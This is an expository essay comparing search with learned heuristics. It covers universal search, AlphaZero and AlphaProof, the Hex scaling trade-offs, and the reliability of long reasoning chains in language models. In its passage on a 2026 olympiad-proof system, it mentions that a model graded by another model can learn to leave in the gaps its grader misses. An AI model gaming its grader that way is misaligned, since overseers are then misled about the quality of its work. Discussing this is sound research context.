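In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described an algorithm that, up to a constant factor, is as fast as the best possible algorithm for any problem whose answers are quick to check. The user doesn't need to know which algorithm is best. *Universal Search* (2003), a blog post on complexity theory, gives a version for factoring in which the computer makes a list of all programs. It spends half its time running the first, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third, and so on, until one of them prints a number that turns out to be a factor. If the tenth program on the list is the fastest, the search takes at most 2^10, or 1,024, times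 as long as running that program alone.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that allots time by program length instead. A program of L bits gets a 2^-L share of the time, the same weight that Solomonoff gave it as a hypothesis, so the slowdown is a factor of 2^L. Theorists call the method optimal because the slowdown doesn't depend on the size of the number to factor. Few useful programs are as short as 50 bits, but even if the fastest one is, the slowdown is about 10^15, as Schaul and Schmidhuber point out in *Towards Practical Universal Search*. A one-second calculation would then take about 36 million years.

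Hutter replaced this factor with 5. His algorithm starts from an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program known to be correct. It spends a tenth of its time listing all possible proofs, looking for any that show another program gives the same answers within a stated time. It spends another tenth computing those time limits for the case at hand. In the remaining 80 per cent, it runs whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit. Because each candidate comes with a proof, the algorithm doesn't have to run them all at length to see which one works.

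On top of the factor of 5, the algorithm takes a fixed number of extra steps, because it has to go through all the shorter proofs before it reaches the useful one. The number of shorter proofs doubles with every extra bit in the useful proof's length. If the useful proof takes 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on the extra steps exceeds 10^300. A computer that performed one step per second for every atom in the observable universe (about 10^80) would need more than 10^200 seconds to perform that many. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants. The method also doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and problems in an unfamiliar environment usually start out poorly specified.

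Knowledge of the subject can make universal search usable. Schaul and Schmidhuber give short codes to programs that experts expect to work. If this shortens the winning program from 50 bits to 20, the slowdown falls from about 10^15 to about a million. The experts' expectations are learned heuristics in a new role, setting which programs the search tries first. If the search reserves half its time for the original, unbiased method, even completely mistaken expectations can only double the running time. The trade-off is that giving some programs short codes means favouring them over others, because a language general enough to express every program gives any particular one a long code.

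Schaul and Schmidhuber tried the idea on 100 satisfiability problems, half of which had no solution. One solver was fast when a solution existed but ran forever when there was none. The other handled both kinds, but more slowly. The researchers gave a third of the time to the slow solver and the rest to the fast one with various random starting points. This combination was never more than three times slower than whichever solver was better for the problem. The success is modest compared with the universal ideal, and it relied on two solvers that people had spent years developing.

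### How AlphaZero combines a network with search

The best-known combination of heuristics and search is a family of game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes one of them, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes in the board and returns an estimate of who will win and a probability for each move, which reflects how promising the move looks. Both outputs are heuristics, and they are useless at first because the network starts with random weights.

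Before each move, the program runs short simulations in its search tree. At every step in a simulation, it picks the move with the highest total of average result so far plus a bonus. The bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is how often the search has already tried it. A move with a probability of 0.4 starts with twice the bonus of a move with 0.2. After three tries, its bonus is half that of the second move if the second is still untried, so the search switches to the second move if their average results are similar. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. In self-play, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and favoured the moves it had tried most often.

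The search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions, so training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates of who will win closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the process repeats. This is a pure form of amortisation, since the network stores the results of past searches for later use. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol.

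AlphaZero applies the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish, it lost no games while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. It could examine roughly 900 times fewer positions because it was good enough at selecting which ones to examine.

Guiding the search with a neural network is less safe than alpha-beta pruning. If the network gives a strong move a probability close to zero, the search may run 1,600 simulations without trying it. More simulations would eventually correct the mistake, but the time for each move is limited.

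Researchers can measure how much the search contributes by switching it off and letting the network choose moves alone. They compare the results using Elo ratings, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) rated AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a later program that builds on it, in a single tournament. The two programs' chess ratings can be compared with each other, but not with the Go ratings.

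| Program | Game | Network alone | Network with search | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | 3,055 | 5,185 | Silver and colleagues |
| AlphaZero | Chess | 1,777 | 2,470 | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela Chess Zero | Chess | 2,292 | 2,858 | Ruoss and colleagues |

The networks are much weaker without search, but they still play well. AlphaGo Zero's network alone was rated less than 100 points below the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, even though that program used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

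AlphaZero may play worse without search partly because of how it learns. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested it on a game small enough to compute the true value of every legal position. It played perfectly with search but considerably worse without it. The network had learned only enough to guide the search well, and it sometimes picked a winning move while predicting a loss. A modified training method produced a network that played equally well with search and much better without it, so the original network had not reached the limit of what a network can store.

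Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to store as much of a chess engine's calculation as they could in a neural network. They took the positions from 10 million online games and had the engine, Stockfish, evaluate every legal move, which amounted to 8,864 days of computation on a single machine. Then they trained the network to predict the 15 billion results. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Nearly every new game soon reaches positions that weren't in the training data, so the network can't have just memorized its moves. It was still rated about 400 points below the Stockfish setting that produced its training data, and it failed 4.6 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, while Stockfish failed 0.2 per cent.

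*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a later network, from the Leela project, that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network won all five games against a human rated above 2,100, which is well below grandmaster level. Stored reasoning can evidently replace a great deal of search in a game with fixed rules and plentiful training data.

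### Paying during training or when the problem arrives

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search a given amount of training can replace in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. The rules are simple, and the game gets harder as the board grows. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play one another. Each step up in board size multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about 7, so the 9 × 9 board needed more than 100,000 times as much as the 3 × 3 board.

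On the 9 × 9 board, training a model with ten times as much computation let it reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This trade-off held until the search covered only a single position. Jones had expected that gaining strength would take much less computation during play than in training. He explains the result by saying that training has to improve the model on every position it might meet, while search only has to improve its answer for the current one.

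The exchange rate between training and search implies a break-even point. Suppose training a model took as much compute as a million searches during play. Training it ten times as long would take as much compute as nine million more searches and cut the compute for each later search by fourteen fifteenths, so the extra training would reduce total compute after about 9.6 million positions. A company that expects billions of similar questions should therefore train for longer, while an agent that faces a strange problem once should search. Judged by compute alone, explicit reasoning is the better choice in unfamiliar environments, provided the agent has rules to reason from.

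*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similarly regular gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago. The smooth curves are therefore less likely to be peculiar to Hex, but the rate of 10 to 15 comes from one game and one family of models.

Developers of language models face the same choice between paying for more training and paying for several attempts at each question. A model that solves a type of problem in 1 per cent of independent attempts needs 100 attempts on average to solve one, if there is a reliable way to check the answers. If further training raises the success rate to 10 per cent, it needs 10. Whether the training is worth the money depends on its price and the number of questions, as in Hex.

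The rate may not carry over to other problems. A Hex program can simulate any sequence of moves perfectly, and every game has a definite winner. A language model with a proof checker or a set of software tests can check its answers in a similar way. A model asked whether a new drug will be safe can generate a hundred candidate answers but have no quick way to tell which is right, so extra computation helps much less. Levin's search has the same weakness, because it also relies on a quick way to check answers.

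### When the laws of physics are known but too costly to solve

Physics has a problem similar to the chess player's. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, and that the only difficulty was that they led to equations much too complicated to solve. Quantum mechanics determines which molecules are stable and how they react. But the electrons in a molecule all repel one another, so chemists can't solve the equation for each electron separately and add up the results.

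The standard exact method starts with a limited set of orbitals, which are regions an electron can occupy, and considers every way of distributing the electrons among them. A water molecule has ten electrons, five of each spin. With a modest set of 24 orbitals, there are 42,504 ways to place the five electrons of each spin, or about 1.8 billion combinations in total, which a computer can handle. Benzene, with 42 electrons and a comparable set of 114 orbitals, has about 10^45 combinations, and all the computers on Earth could not store one number for each. Even then, the result would be exact only for the chosen orbitals, and a larger set would have even more combinations.

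Chemists use approximations instead. Coupled cluster theory is accurate, but the computing time for a widely used form of it grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. Density functional theory is much faster because its computing time typically grows as the cube. It uses a formula to calculate the energy from the overall density of the electrons. An exact formula exists in principle, but nobody knows it, and many of the approximate ones contain constants that chemists have fitted to measurements or to more demanding calculations. Predictions made with those formulas rest partly on experience, even though the underlying law is known. If a chemist has the substance at hand, measuring its properties may well take less work than deriving them.

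## Can good heuristics be derived by thinking instead of by practice?

AlphaZero learned its heuristics from millions of practice games, and chemists fitted the constants in their formulas to measurements. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has no such data, but without heuristics its search would take far too long. It would do much better if it could derive good heuristics from the rules alone. For some problems this is easy, and programmers have done it for decades.

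### Heuristics from easier versions of a problem

Suppose a program uses A-star search to find the shortest drive to a city 100 kilometres away. One road runs 50 kilometres to a town that is 60 kilometres from the city in a straight line. Another runs 40 kilometres to a village that is 130 kilometres from the city in a straight line. No road is shorter than a straight line, so any route through the town is at least 110 kilometres long, and any route through the village is at least 170. The program tries the town first and finds a 75-kilometre road from there to the city, for a total of 125. It can then stop without checking any roads out of the village.

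The heuristic can be derived without driving any routes. The straight-line distance is the solution to an easier problem, in which cars can leave the road. Computer scientists call this method relaxation. They remove a constraint, solve the easier problem, and use the answer to guide the search for a solution to the original. Removing a constraint never makes the best route longer, so the estimate is never too high and the search still finds the shortest route. But if the city is just across an estuary with no bridge, the estimate is far too low, and the program will try every lane along the shore before it searches inland.

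A program can also relax a problem by itself. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a tile may move to a neighbouring square if that square is empty. If the program deletes the condition about the empty square, every tile can go straight to its place, and the total distance the tiles travel is a lower limit on the number of moves needed in the original puzzle.

In 2022 the AI researcher John Wentworth used methods like this to argue for what he calls general-purpose search, a process that takes in any problem from a broad class and returns a plan. The crudest version lists every possible plan and scores each one. Wentworth points out that people who solve hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. A subproblem is also a problem, so the process can call itself to solve it.

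*Searching for Search* (2022), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, adds that constraints are often useful for many goals at once. For example, nearly every long trip requires booking a flight and getting to the airport. An agent that has worked out the main constraints of a new environment could therefore reuse them for most of its goals there.

Chess shows the strengths and limits of a derived heuristic. A player can estimate a piece's value by counting the squares it attacks on an empty board, ignoring the other pieces that would get in the way. Averaged over all squares, a knight attacks 5.25, a bishop 8.75 and a rook 14. If the rules changed so that knights moved like bishops, the player could revise the knight's value at once. But under the normal rules, the count makes a knight worth only 60 per cent of a bishop, while centuries of play have taught people to value the two about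 equally. Knights can jump over other pieces, which gives them no advantage on an empty board.

### Is knowing the environment enough?

In the LessWrong essay *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis applies this idea to heuristics in general. He defines a heuristic as a recorded correlation: in a certain environment, an agent with a certain goal is likely to achieve it by taking a certain action. He argues that an agent needs to know only the environment's structure and its own goal to work out the right action. Practice adds no further information, because that structure already determines the outcome of every practice run. Practice is useful because it is often the easiest way to learn the structure.

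His example is noughts and crosses. Someone who has just heard the rules can see that the centre is a good first move, and counting confirms it. The centre is on four of the eight winning lines, a corner on three and an edge square on two. Ruthenis calls the centre a good move but perhaps not the optimal one, and he is right to be careful, because a corner is the better choice against someone who makes mistakes. Only one of the opponent's eight replies to a corner opening avoids a forced loss, compared with four after a centre opening. A player can work this out from the rules alone, but it takes more thought than counting lines, and in chess nobody could work out everything the rules imply.

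Ruthenis thinks people overrate practice partly because fast intuition gets more of the brain's resources than slow, abstract reasoning. A superintelligence would have far more resources for reasoning, so he expects it to succeed on its first try even in entirely new fields, such as nanotechnology.

Several readers disagreed. One noted that the essay names no major engineering breakthrough made without hands-on trials. Ruthenis replied that engineers could learn everything they need for a rocket from small experiments, including ones that don't involve rockets, and then build it correctly the first time. He said they don't work this way because it would cost too much. Under his approach, engineers would still need experiments, though they wouldn't need to learn from crashed prototypes.

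Another reader argued that no intelligence could play an unfamiliar pinball table expertly after seeing only a photograph, because the photograph doesn't show the worn bumpers or the slight unevenness of the surface. The reader thought it wouldn't need thousands of games either, because it could learn what matters from camera recordings of the ball crossing the table from several directions. Ruthenis agreed, because he sees measuring the table and playing on it as two ways to get the same information.

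Even a very good scan of the table would not let anyone plan a whole game in advance. If each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by ten, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to a centimetre after four bounces. People can still play well because they see where the ball is going and adjust. A device that corrects itself as it goes can likewise succeed where no advance plan could. So Ruthenis is too quick to argue that if physics limits precision, no technology can get past the limit, whether people design it by trial and error or by theory.

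The strongest objection to Ruthenis's argument is that an agent could know every fundamental law and still lack the knowledge of its environment's structure that the argument assumes. One reader pointed out that the laws of physics usually take too much computation to apply directly, so people need coarser models. Newton's mechanics is a coarse model that works very well for planets, but nobody has anything as convenient for rocket engines or the stock market. The reader argued that most experiments serve to find out which simplifications, such as the approximate formulas of quantum chemistry, are accurate enough and under what conditions.

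Ruthenis also argues that existing data may already determine much more than people have worked out. He cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded with data scientists already had. This is good evidence that people could learn much more from their data. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades, so its success came from learned heuristics rather than derivation. Another reader observed that drug companies already use machine learning to screen molecules, and that most new drugs still fail, usually in tests on rats and mice.

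The two sides disagree less than it first appears. The reader who raised pinball agreed that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments than people do, and insisted only that it would need some. For that reader, the open question is whether it could do 500 years of research in five weeks or would need 50 years.

### Would training produce a general-purpose search?

Developers train AI systems instead of writing out their methods, so a system will have a general-purpose search only if training produces one. Those who expect training to produce search argue that training favours compact programs and search is compact. For example, a short program that looks ahead can replace a thick book of chess openings.

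In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov replies that the shortest program is often very slow. Perhaps the shortest program for sorting a deck of cards shuffles it, checks whether it is in order, and repeats. With ten cards, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average. Training a neural network instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, with perhaps 50 sequential steps. Any step used for search can't be used for a better stored answer, so Vendrov expects training to produce something closer to a bundle of heuristics. He allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, which have no regularities to store.

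Vendrov and Wentworth debated this in the comments, and some of their disagreement was about the word "search". Vendrov uses it for methods that evaluate many candidates before choosing one. By that standard, people hardly search at all, because they may consider only a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstractions for the rest. Wentworth sees this behaviour as an advanced form of search because it works on a wide range of problems. An agent in an unfamiliar environment needs that breadth, however few candidates it considers.

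*Searching for Search* looks at transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and its authors say they are confused about the answer. They give two reasons for doubt. Information passes through a transformer's layers once, in order, so the transformer can't fit in a search that needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow. Each layer also has its own weights, so a network that needs the same subroutine at several stages has to learn it several times.

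Both limits apply to a single pass through the network, which produces one word or part of a word. Models that write out long chains of reasoning read their own output back in, so they can take thousands of further steps, reusing the same weights each time. This removes much of the obstacle the 2022 essay described. But the steps these models write may be mostly familiar routines rather than a search that would work on any kind of problem.

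### A simple core or a mass of content?

This dispute rests on an older one about what intelligence consists of. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. If a few deep insights were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

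Hanson takes the same view of minds. According to the research group AI Impacts, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. On this view, an agent in a strange environment would have to build up new content, however clever its architecture.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's case lacked a strong feedback loop, in which a competitor uses what it produces to make itself more capable. He thinks such a loop explains why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Language models have not settled the argument. Their training method is simple and general, as Yudkowsky's side might have hoped, but they become useful only after learning from an enormous amount of human writing.

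In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of Yudkowsky's position. He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet and that language models lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. Its design has to fit in a small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that same brain invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes guesses that someone who knew the algorithm could train a human-level AI on a single gaming graphics card.

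One objection is that someone would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. He answers that people took a surprisingly long time to put wheels on suitcases, but this shows only that simple ideas can go unnoticed for a long time. The cortex is better evidence because it shows that a general learner can have a fairly short description.

Byrnes's account is weaker evidence that a mind can do without practice, because he describes a learning algorithm and his own examples involve learning. He writes that a person who takes the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves rapidly within a few hours, but those hours are practice. Someone who decides to become an industrial designer usually trains for years.

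No single brain invented rockets, either. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that when a generation of animals dies, everything it learned is lost. People avoid much of this loss by teaching one another. Vendrov likewise credits human success mainly to language and imitation, which let knowledge accumulate over centuries. If so, the cortex supports Byrnes's view that a learner can be simple, but also Hanson's view that it then has a lot to learn.

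### How AlphaProof practises for a single problem

AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from Google DeepMind, is a good test of these arguments because it works where the rules are completely known. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how it handles problems it can't solve at first.

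Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof combines a neural network with search. The network suggests the next steps in a proof and estimates how many remain. It first learned from code, mathematical writing and human proofs. Then it practised on about 80 million formal problems. A language model had produced these by translating roughly a million problems from ordinary language, often in several versions. Mistranslations did no harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting problems. This main round of practice took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day).

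If a new problem resists the search, AlphaProof starts training again, this time for that problem alone:

1. A language model writes variants of the problem, guided by 791 examples. It may simplify the problem, generalise it, propose an intermediate result or look for an analogy. A separate program makes systematic changes to the assumptions and the goal.
2. The most promising variants become the starting point for more, in up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands.
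3. A copy of AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. It learns only from attempts that Lean has confirmed.
4. The process stops when the copy proves the original problem or runs out of time.

The researchers tried this on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after two to three days of training on each. One of the three was the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was worth a silver medal, one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean beforehand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof,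 a language model supplied 500 guesses, and for two of the problems AlphaProof quickly refuted most of them.

Hubert and colleagues also ran AlphaProof on 258 earlier olympiad problems and 189 from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | Method | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | Search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
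| 12 TPU-hours | Search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days | Training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days | Training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants helps, but it also uses far more computation. Going from 2 minutes to 12 hours multiplies the computation by 360, and going from 12 hours to 500 days multiplies it by another 1,000. If search had kept improving at its earlier rate for each tenfold increase in computation, it would have reached about 56 per cent on the olympiad problems and 53 per cent on the Putnam, two or three points below the results from training on variants. Search may well level off before reaching those scores, and Hubert and colleagues say that training on variants often solves problems that more search cannot. These figures alone don't show how much better training on variants is than more search.

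### Reasoning or practice?

The finished proof is first-principles reasoning in the strictest sense, since every step follows from stated axioms, but AlphaProof learned how to find it through practice. Hubert and colleagues compare the method to the mathematician George Pólya's advice that students stuck on a problem should first solve a related, easier one. Some of the variants resemble relaxed problems, because they drop or weaken a condition. But besides using the solution as a guide, AlphaProof changes its network to make similar steps more likely next time.

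This example supports Ruthenis's argument about information, because AlphaProof gathers no new facts about the outside world during those two or three days, and everything it learns about proofs already follows from Lean's rules. But knowing the rules did not immediately give it good heuristics. It had to work through an enormous number of exercises, much as those who believe in practice would predict, though it made up the exercises itself. It also had help from human mathematics, from which the language model learned which variants might be useful. In a field where people have written nothing, an agent would have to learn this on its own.

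Practice of this kind works because Lean is, in the researchers' words, a "perfectly simulated environment", so a step it accepts during practice will also be acceptable in the final proof. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a system without that guarantee. It writes proofs in ordinary language, looks for gaps and repairs them, and during training it turns recent failures into new repair exercises. Another language model grades the proofs, which the paper acknowledges makes training more vulnerable to the grader's quirks. If the grader overlooks a certain kind of gap, the system can learn to leave it in its proofs.

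The same problem arises whenever an agent practises in a model of the physical world. Suppose a driver learns to brake in a simulator that assumes dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.8. She learns that she can stop from 72 kilometres an hour in about 25 metres. If the real road is wet and the coefficient is 0.4, she needs about 51 metres. More simulated stops would only make her more confident in the wrong distance, but she would discover the mistake if she braked once on an empty wet road.

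If she knows that she doesn't know the friction, she can practise in the simulator on many surfaces, from dry asphalt to ice, and learn that the best first move on any unfamiliar road is to press the brake gently and see how the car responds. The simulator still has to include a surface like the real one and correctly model how cars slow down.

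## How reliable are long chains of explicit reasoning?

AlphaProof can practise on its own because Lean checks every step of its proofs. Most reasoning has no such check, and even rare errors add up over a long chain of steps. A reasoner that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps in a row right, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting 1,000 in a row right.

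Checking makes long chains much more reliable. If a checker catches and corrects nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 is left wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises to about 90 per cent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to a given level. If the accuracy per step is p and the level is s, the number of steps is ln(s) / ln(p).

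| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps before the chance of success drops to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets it go ten times as far on long tasks, though on a test of single questions the same rise would look as if progress had nearly stopped.

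### Errors that cause more errors

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of going wrong, whatever happened before it, and that a single wrong step ruins the result. The 90 per cent figure also assumes that the checker never changes a correct step. If it wrongly changes 1 per cent of them, the chance of completing 100 steps falls to about 33 per cent, which is lower than without a checker.

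Checking everything twice may not help either. If a second check catches nine in ten of the errors that the first one missed, the chance of success rises to 99 per cent. But if all the remaining errors are ones the checker can't recognise, the second check adds nothing. Someone who doesn't know how to spell "accommodate" will miss the mistake however often she proofreads her letter.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the chance of an error stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers from -99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first sum right nearly every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best model's chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per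 cent within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of a model's earlier answers to vary how many were wrong. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the model did on turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. One plausible reason is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

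Models that had learned to reason before each answer didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a separate test, the researchers measured the longest list of words whose numbers a model could add up in one go at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, which corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps if errors are independent. The next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

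### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A few months earlier, researchers at Apple had reported what looked like a much harder limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disc may move at a time, and a larger disc may never sit on a smaller one.
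- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward.
- In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds failed every time. In the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, most failed with three pairs, which take only 11 moves. The models also wrote less reasoning as puzzles approached the size at which they always failed, although they were mostly well below their output limit. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no real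 difference.

A constant error rate can't explain all of this, because it would put the first mistake at about the same move in every large Hanoi puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten discs, but fewer than 50 with twelve.

Lawsen (2025) blamed the tests in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. The Apple team's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs used a boat that holds three, which makes them impossible to solve, but models still scored zero for not solving them. The Tower of Hanoi tests asked for a complete list of moves, at about ten tokens (words or parts of words) per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 discs. Some models stopped listing moves and said they were keeping the answer short. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that would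 print the moves for 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

The unsolvable puzzles were a mistake, and the Apple team dropped them from a revised version, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. The output limit explains much less. A solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit, and the models typically made their first wrong move around the fortieth move. Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much room they have. That might explain why a model leaves its list of moves unfinished, but not why it makes an illegal move near the beginning.

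Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, removed the length problem by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They rarely broke a rule, but they often moved the same discs back and forth without making progress.

Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty.

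The Hanoi failures therefore seem real for the models of early 2025, but the models could state the method correctly and failed only in carrying it out. An agent with a computer could avoid these failures by writing and running a program. The Apple team ruled this out because it wanted to test the models' own reasoning. The restriction matters for problems where nobody knows how to turn the reasoning into a program.

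### A million steps without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The model, GPT-4.1-mini, doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers. Each call covered a single move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new positions.

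The system asked the model for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate the researchers found for the model's shorter responses, and that all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. The odds that the wrong answer wins are then (1/999)^k, where k is the required lead. With a lead of two votes, about one move in a million goes wrong, so the chance of completing the puzzle is 35 per cent. With a lead of three, it is 99.9 per cent. At this error rate, a task a thousand times as long would need a lead of four votes for the same chance of success.

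Voting works this well only when the task is split into small pieces. If each call had to produce hundreds of moves, most calls would contain a mistake, and the system would need an enormous number of calls for one answer to win the vote. Sinha and colleagues found that voting on complete answers hardly increased the number of steps a model could handle.

Voting also doesn't help if the votes are all wrong on the same step. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model sometimes produced long, confused responses, and that about one in ten of its responses longer than 700 tokens was wrong. Their system discarded responses that were too long or in the wrong format. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than they would have been if the errors were independent. Even with the filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

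The researchers had chosen the strategy and divided the task into steps beforehand, so they tested how well the model followed instructions rather than whether it could find a solution. Each move also had one correct answer, and the prompt contained all the information needed to find it. Scientific derivations rarely meet these conditions. If a hundred copies of Marcel Grossmann had voted on whether his equations reduced to Newton's law, they would probably all have made the same assumption about static fields and agreed on the wrong answer.

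### Half the time or four times in five

Real tasks rarely divide into a million identical steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how AI agents do on longer software tasks. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which METR expects it to succeed four times in five.

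*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that models' 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. A model that completes half of all five-hour tasks would therefore complete 80 per cent of tasks only if they took about 50 to 75 minutes. The paper had too little data to measure horizons at 95 per cent or above, which many employers would care about more.

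If agents had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the gap would be smaller. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord calculated that the 80 per cent horizon would be about a third of the 50 per cent one, or roughly 97 minutes for the same model. He later changed his mind about the constant rate, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

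Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success rates can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works on a task. Suppose half of an agent's tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure per minute and the other half carry 10 per cent. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5 per cent. After an hour, nearly all the attempts still running are on the safer tasks, so the average has dropped to about 1 per cent, although no task has become safer.

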